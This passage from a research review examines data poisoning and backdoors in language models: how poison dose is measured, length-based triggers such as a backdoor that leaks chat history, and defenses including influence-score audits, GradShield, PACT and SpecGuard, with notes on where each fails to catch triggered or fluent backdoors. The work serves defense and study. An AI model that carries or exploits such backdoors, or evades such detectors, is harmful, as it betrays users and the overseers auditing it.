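A 100-token trap repeated 100 times (10,000 tokens in total) had a detection score of 0.639, while a 25-token trap repeated 1,000 times (25,000 tokens) scored only 0.557. The standard error is about 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The longer traps were easier to detect with a tenth of the copies and less than half the tokens, so neither the number of copies nor the total number of tokens alone can explain all the results in the table.

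A longer trap can be easier to detect even if the model has learned each token equally well, because the test has more tokens to average over. Less predictable traps were also easier to detect, as the arithmetic of the loss would suggest. Among 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, detection improved from about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to 0.8 for the least predictable.

The number of copies also overstates the exposure, because all the copies of a trap were in one book. The average book had 98,000 tokens, and the model read 2,048 at a time. With a thousand copies of a 50-token trap, each window would hold about 14 of them, and the model could copy all but the first from earlier text in the window. This trap appeared in about 70 windows per pass through the book, compared with about 45 for the 100-token trap with a hundred copies. That may be why the two were about equally detectable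 (0.627 and 0.639). The same limit would apply to an attacker who enlarges one web page by repeating the poison.

A more recent fine-tuning experiment shows that copying can strongly reduce learning. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify questions from bank customers. They added records whose responses ended with a made-up four-digit code. In some runs the masked prompt also contained the code, and in others they blanked it out of the prompt. They later hid the code in every case and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them.

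When the training prompt did not contain the code, the correct code typically ranked first after 16 appearances, but when the prompt did contain it, the typical rank was still worse than 4,300th after 64 appearances, which is close to chance. The responses were the same in both cases, and the target tokens counted the same way in the loss. The prompt therefore largely determined what the model learned from the response, even though the prompt had no weight in the loss and the response had full weight.

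A code's rank also depended on when it appeared in training. With eight appearances and a constant learning rate, the typical rank was about 780th for codes that appeared in the first fifth of training and first for codes that appeared in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell during training, early codes typically ranked about 23rd and late ones about 4,000th. The rank also depended on how often other planted codes appeared. A code with four appearances typically ranked about 970th when all the codes had four, but first when some of the others appeared more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the length of the codes fixed within each task, so their results do not show whether a longer code needs fewer repetitions.

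### Length as a trigger

In all these experiments, length is a property of the training text that may affect the dose, but it can also be the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave whenever the input reached a certain number of tokens, regardless of its content. The dose was still the number of poisoned examples. Ninety poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91%, and the rate leveled off near 100% when about 5% of the examples were poisoned.

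Wen and colleagues then tested which signal activates the trigger in a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The model gives the attacker's topic for inputs of 90 tokens or more. A language model assigns each token a position number. On inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, adding 80 to every position number left the share of attacker's answers at 24%, about chance. Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised the share to 82%, and tripling it raised the share to 100%. Adding padding that the model does not process had no effect. The model had therefore learned to respond to the distances between the tokens it processes, not to the input's physical length or place in the window.

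Ordinary use can set off such a backdoor. In simulated conversations, a model trained to send the chat history to an attacker tried to do so in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 78% of those with at least 700.

A length trigger could also arise by accident in an experiment on dose. If the poisoned inputs are all longer than the clean ones, the model may learn to treat length as part of the trigger. Researchers could then mistake its lower rate of misbehavior on short test prompts for the effect of a weak dose. Adding a few long clean examples may not prevent this. When Wen and colleagues mixed in 100 clean examples above the length threshold, the attack success rate was still 95%.

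## Which dose should risk analysts and defenders track?

A risk analyst estimating the cost of an attack and a defender auditing a training set need different units because attackers and developers know different things. Attackers know how many comments, documents or fine-tuning examples they have placed, but usually not the size of the final dataset, the loss mask, the averaging rule or the number of epochs. The developer knows all four but may not know which examples contain poison.

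### Estimating an attacker's cost

The number of poisoned documents or examples that reach the training set is the most useful measure for estimating an attacker's effort. Attackers spend time or money on each placement, and this count predicted success better than the poison rate did when researchers added unrelated clean data. An analyst can estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to target by dividing the count by the chance that a targeted page is included, which Graf and colleagues estimated at about 0.13%.

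An example count means little unless it is reported with the behavior, the training recipe and the length of each example. Thresholds ranged from about 15 examples to at least 750 across behaviors and recipes. Until an experiment separates the effect of the number of documents from that of the number of tokens, an analyst can give two estimates, one assuming that documents set the dose and the other assuming that tokens do.

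Some attackers control a share of the data instead of a fixed number of examples. A contractor who labels 5% of a company's comparisons controls about 2,100 of 42,500, and would control about 21,000 if the company collected ten times as many. A larger dataset therefore doesn't protect against this attacker. The analyst can still convert the share into a count by multiplying it by the planned size of the dataset.

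### What each unit predicts

An auditor inside the company can measure more than the example count. The table lists the main units of dose and, for each, a result that unit doesn't explain.

| Unit | What it helps predict | Who can measure it | Result that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples or documents | Whether a backdoor installs as unrelated clean data grows | The attacker, or an auditor who has found the poison | Sun and colleagues more than doubled ASR at the same count by using five mentions per response |
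| Exposures | The effect of extra epochs, roughly | The developer | In Clarke and colleagues' tests, 500,000 exposures to 50,000 lists produced some German, but 750,000 exposures to 15,000 lists produced none |
| Example poison rate | Little, once the count is known | An auditor who has found the poison | Pallakonda and colleagues installed no backdoor with fewer than 750 examples, even at a rate of almost half |
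| Poison rate among examples with the trigger | How much clean responses weaken the triggered behavior | An auditor who knows the trigger | It was 100% both for the 100 documents that failed and for the 250 that worked in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs |
| Total poisoned tokens | The strength of a brand preference before instruction tuning | The attacker, or an auditor who has found the poison | Meeus and colleagues detected 10,000 tokens of long traps more easily than 25,000 tokens of short ones |
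| Token poison rate | Little, when the target is short | An auditor who has found the poison | Longer responses raised it about ninefold in *PoisonForge*, while mean ASR fell by two-thirds |
| Target share of the loss | The direction of change when the mask or the number of mentions changes | A developer who knows the target | The same change of mask cut ASR by 21% in one model and 88% in another |
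| Steps containing poison | Why poison works more efficiently when it is spread out | The developer | Similar numbers of steps installed the hidden tool call or failed to, depending on how much poison each step contained |
| Response position | The effect of moving a target within a long response | Anyone who knows the target | Late placement also beat free placement in *PoisonForge* |

### An audit of two datasets

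Suppose an auditor compares two datasets. Each has 1,000 clean examples, with 70-token prompts and 100-token responses, and ten suspect examples that each mention a two-token name once. In the first dataset, the suspect responses are 100 tokens long and the name appears in the first fifth. In the second, they are 1,000 tokens long and the name can appear anywhere. The developer uses completion-only loss.

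| Measure | Short responses, early targets | Long responses, scattered targets | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect examples | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Example poison rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | Tie |
| Token poison rate | 1.0% | 5.9% | Long, by a factor of 6 |
| Target share, all response tokens weighted equally | 0.0198% | 0.0182% | Short, by 9% |
| Target share, square-root rule | 0.0198% | 0.0061% | Short, by a factor of 3 |
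| Target share, sequence-mean loss | 0.0198% | 0.0020% | Short, by a factor of 10 |

The closest real comparison comes from the *PoisonForge* runs on poems, where the average attack success rate was 44% for short responses with early targets and 14% for long responses with freely placed targets. The target share ranks these two datasets correctly under every averaging rule, while the token poison rate ranks them in the wrong order. However, the size of the target share depends on the averaging rule, so an auditor has to use the rule that the developer will train with.

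The table's figures do not reflect placement, which probably accounted for most of the gap in *PoisonForge*. The auditor should also report the range of response positions, which is 0 to 0.2 in the first dataset and 0 to 1 in the second.

A target token's weight also depends on batch composition. With token-mean loss and one suspect example in a batch of 32, a target token weighs 1/3,200 in the first dataset and 1/4,100 in the second, a difference of 28% rather than 9%. If the trainer groups responses by length, all ten long responses could end up in the same batch, where each target token would weigh 1/12,200.

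The auditor can also estimate how strongly each target token pushes the model by running the original model on the suspect examples and multiplying the token's weight by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Repeating the measurement at later checkpoints would show how quickly the dose per exposure falls as the model learns the name.

### Why influence scores can favor short examples

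This audit starts with a list of suspects. A developer without one can try to find them with influence scores, which estimate how training on one example would change the model's output elsewhere. A common score is the dot product of two gradients,

influence(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′),

where z is a training example and z′ is an output of concern, such as a harmful answer. If the gradients point in similar directions, a training step on z lowers the loss on z′ and makes that answer more likely.

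Researchers usually define ℓ as the average loss over the response, so its gradient is the average of the individual tokens' gradients, which point in different directions and partly cancel. If they were independent and equally large, the size of the average would shrink as 1/√n for a response of n tokens, and a 4-token response would have a gradient five times as large as a 100-token one. *LESS* (2024), which describes a method for selecting fine-tuning data, reports that gradient size falls with length. The dot product therefore gives short examples far too much weight, which led to markedly worse models. *LESS* instead uses cosine similarity, which divides each gradient by its size before comparing directions.

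Short responses also contain a larger fraction of hard-to-predict tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured the loss on ordinary instruction data. Responses of 4 to 9 tokens had average losses between 2 and 12, while those of 40 tokens or more mostly had average losses between 1 and 4. The first token was hard to predict at any length, and the end-of-response token was hard to predict when it came after only a few words. In a long response, many easier tokens bring the average down.

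In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored harmless examples by the squared size of their gradients. More than 90% of the top-scoring examples had exceptionally short answers. To correct for this, they added the logarithm of the answer's length to the logarithm of the score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues correct it differently. They scale each example's update to the same size within each part of the network, then measure whether it points toward the weights of a model trained on harmful data or toward those of a safety-trained one. They ranked harmless examples by this score and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five sets of 1,000, from the highest risk to the lowest. The attack success rate fell at every step, from 73.7% to 0.6%. When they ranked the examples by Guan and colleagues' corrected score, the rate was 3.7%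 for the highest-risk set and 9.0% for the lowest, so adding a length term did not produce a useful ranking here. But for some other models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose the weights used to compute scores partly by checking which ones predicted the outcome, which makes those results look better than they should.

The two groups also disagree about whether very short answers are dangerous. Guan and colleagues found that 100 examples with answers of fewer than four tokens made Llama-2-7B-Chat much more harmful. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B had its lowest ASR, 1.8%, after training on 1,000 examples with answers averaging three tokens. The models, number of examples and judges all differ, so a short answer is not a reliable sign of danger or safety.

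Whether the preference for short examples is an error depends on how the developer averages the loss. Under sequence-mean loss, tokens in short responses have more weight, so a score based on averaged gradients reflects the training. Under token-mean loss, an example contributes the sum of its token gradients, so the averaged score understates the contribution of an n-token response by a factor of n. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) shows that the choice between summing and averaging can also matter for a related score that does not use gradients. For malicious responses, the summed score had a correlation of +0.18 with length, while the per-token score had a correlation of −0.18. An auditor should therefore weight tokens as the developer does before deciding that a score needs correcting.

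Cosine similarity discards the size of the gradient, which is part of the dose, so an example the model has already learned can score as high as one that would change it a lot. It also depends strongly on format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats. After an adjustment for noise, the similarity was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same kind of format and about zero for the same task in different kinds of format. An audit that compares training data with harmful answers written as lists could therefore flag harmless lists.

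*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided the format problem by comparing 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. It tested whether the insecure examples' gradients were closer than the secure examples' to those of the harmful, non-coding answers that models give after training on insecure code. The insecure example scored higher in 60.4% of random pairs for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. Even at 86.5%, a typical poisoned example hidden among 1,000 clean ones would rank below about 135 of them.

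The method can score 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. Reddy and colleagues removed the top-scoring 20% from a dataset of that size, which lowered the success rate of a jailbreak attack by up to 22%. A filter this broad can improve safety overall, but it does not narrow the dataset to a few suspect examples.

Scoring individual tokens would avoid averaging altogether. *LESS* notes that this might work better but would take an extremely large amount of compute with ordinary gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that needs less compute. It uses gradients of the model's internal representations and scores all of an example's tokens in one backward pass. An auditor could then combine the token scores with the trainer's own weights.

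### Filtering examples by their effect on the first token

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies an influence score to the first token of a model's reply. A safety-trained model usually begins its reply to a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot", while a compromised model tends to begin with "Sure". The score estimates how much training on an example would lower the model's preference for "I" over "Sure". A statistical fit to all the scores sets a cutoff, and the filter removes examples that score above it.

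In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Filtering the data cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 1% without changing summary quality. Another test used 100 examples that look harmless but give the model an obedient identity. Filtering cut ASR from 75% to 1%, while Llama Guard, a filter that examines only the content, left it at 53%. When 90% of the data was harmful, one round of filtering barely helped, and a second reduced ASR from 95% to 25%.

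Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training, which Hu and colleagues count as a 25% overhead on a four-epoch job. A contaminated dataset takes about nine epochs in total instead of four, because defenders train a model, find that it fails a safety test, score the data and train again.

A dataset that passes the initial safety test skips the filter. A backdoored model could pass because the test prompts do not contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their study. They also do not report checking whether their score favors short responses.

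### Changing the loss as a defense

Developers can also leave suspect examples in the data and limit what the model learns from them. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang and colleagues do this with PACT, a defense built on the 50 safety tokens described earlier. At each response position, PACT compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original and adds a KL penalty to the training loss when their relative probabilities for those 50 tokens differ. The penalty is heaviest on the tokens whose probabilities safety training had raised most. Because a harmful prompt can make even the frozen copy less likely to refuse, PACT blends in predictions that the copy makes without seeing the prompt, especially near the start of the response.

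The table compares three ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones: standard fine-tuning, the early-token penalty of Qi and colleagues, and PACT. The harmful-output rates come from tests on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Task and measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early-token penalty | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems, accuracy | 56.6% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
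| Math problems, harmful outputs | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Sentiment, accuracy | 87.2% | 95.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Sentiment, harmful outputs | 7.0% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| News topics, accuracy | 83.2% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| News topics, harmful outputs | 7.0% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |

On math problems, the early-token penalty kept the model from learning anything and still left most outputs harmful. The penalty's effect on learning depends on the model, though. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it gave slightly higher math accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (77.6% against 75.6%).

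PACT reduced accuracy less, but it also reduces accuracy for developers whose data is clean. With no harmful examples in the news dataset, it lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6% and harmful outputs only from 8% to 6%.

The choice of 50 tokens explains less of the benefit than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, a penalty on the whole vocabulary left harmful outputs at 73%, and restricting it to the safety tokens reduced this only to 69%. Weighting the tokens by importance lowered the rate to 51.5%, and blending in predictions made without the prompt lowered it further to 10.5%. The final component, which fades out this blending later in the response, raised the rate slightly to 13.5%.

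Full-token loss is simpler and roughly halved the mean attack success rate in *PoisonForge*, though only on three models, and its effect on ordinary learning is unknown. Changing the averaging rule does not protect against poisoning in general, because a rule that weakens the effect of short poisoned responses can strengthen the effect of long ones in which every token is a target.

Filtering is therefore the better first choice when a developer can find the harmful examples, since it removed nearly all the measured harm with little drop in ordinary performance. Changing the training loss is a reasonable second defense if the developer measures how it affects performance on the actual task. Neither GradShield nor PACT has been shown to work against triggered backdoors, and there is no obvious reason a penalty on refusal tokens would stop a model from naming a brand or making a hidden tool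 call.

### Monitoring the first tokens of a response

Length can also dilute a defender's measurements after training. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) detects active backdoors with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects each one. The chance of acceptance is Σ min(p, q), where p and q are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model give to each possible token. This chance falls as the two models' probabilities diverge. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the main model, a clean draft model's predictions do not shift to match, so the main model rejects more of its proposals.

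The researchers tested four backdoors in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The average acceptance rate over a whole response distinguished triggered from clean queries with an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rate over the first eight tokens had an AUROC of 0.94. When the researchers added 200 tokens of harmless text to the triggered responses, the whole-response AUROC fell to 0.54, while the early-token AUROC fell only to 0.89.

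Averaging over a long response dilutes early rejections, much as a target is diluted in the loss. Suppose the main model normally accepts 65% of proposals but rejects the first five in a triggered response. The average acceptance rate is then 24% over the first eight tokens but 63% over 205 tokens. For the simplest of the four backdoors, acceptance recovered by about the sixth token, because by then the draft model could predict the rest of the attacker's fixed text.

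An early-token statistic would miss a behavior that begins late, such as a hidden tool call. Wen and colleagues suggest searching for the segment with the lowest acceptance instead. Their detector also did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57, on a backdoor that promotes a brand in fluent, ordinary-looking text. Catching 95% of triggered queries meant flagging 3% to 10% of clean ones. If one query in 10,000 contained the trigger, each real detection would come with roughly 350 to 1,000 false alarms.

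### When clean data changes the effect

Any audit that scores examples one at a time can miss harm that depends on the rest of the dataset. GradShield computes its scores with the original model, so an example gets the same score whatever else is in the dataset. But in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, poisoned number lists had no visible effect until clean lists were added, so scoring each example before training could not have distinguished the harmless dataset from the dangerous one.

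Even without such interactions, influence scores can be poor predictors of what happens when developers remove or reweight examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to those effects in language models.

A developer can address part of this by auditing the final mixture instead of each source file, and by repeating the audit whenever someone adds data. The most direct test is to train one trial model on the full mixture and another without the suspect examples, then compare their behavior. This comparison reveals a backdoor only if the test prompts contain the trigger.

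A company that receives only a finished model cannot measure the dose, but it may be able to look for traces of the trigger. Khilar compared the weights of suspect models with those of clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how unusually the weights had changed for it. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. The models had fewer than a billion weights and had learned one synthetic task, so the method may not work on the much larger models that companies use.
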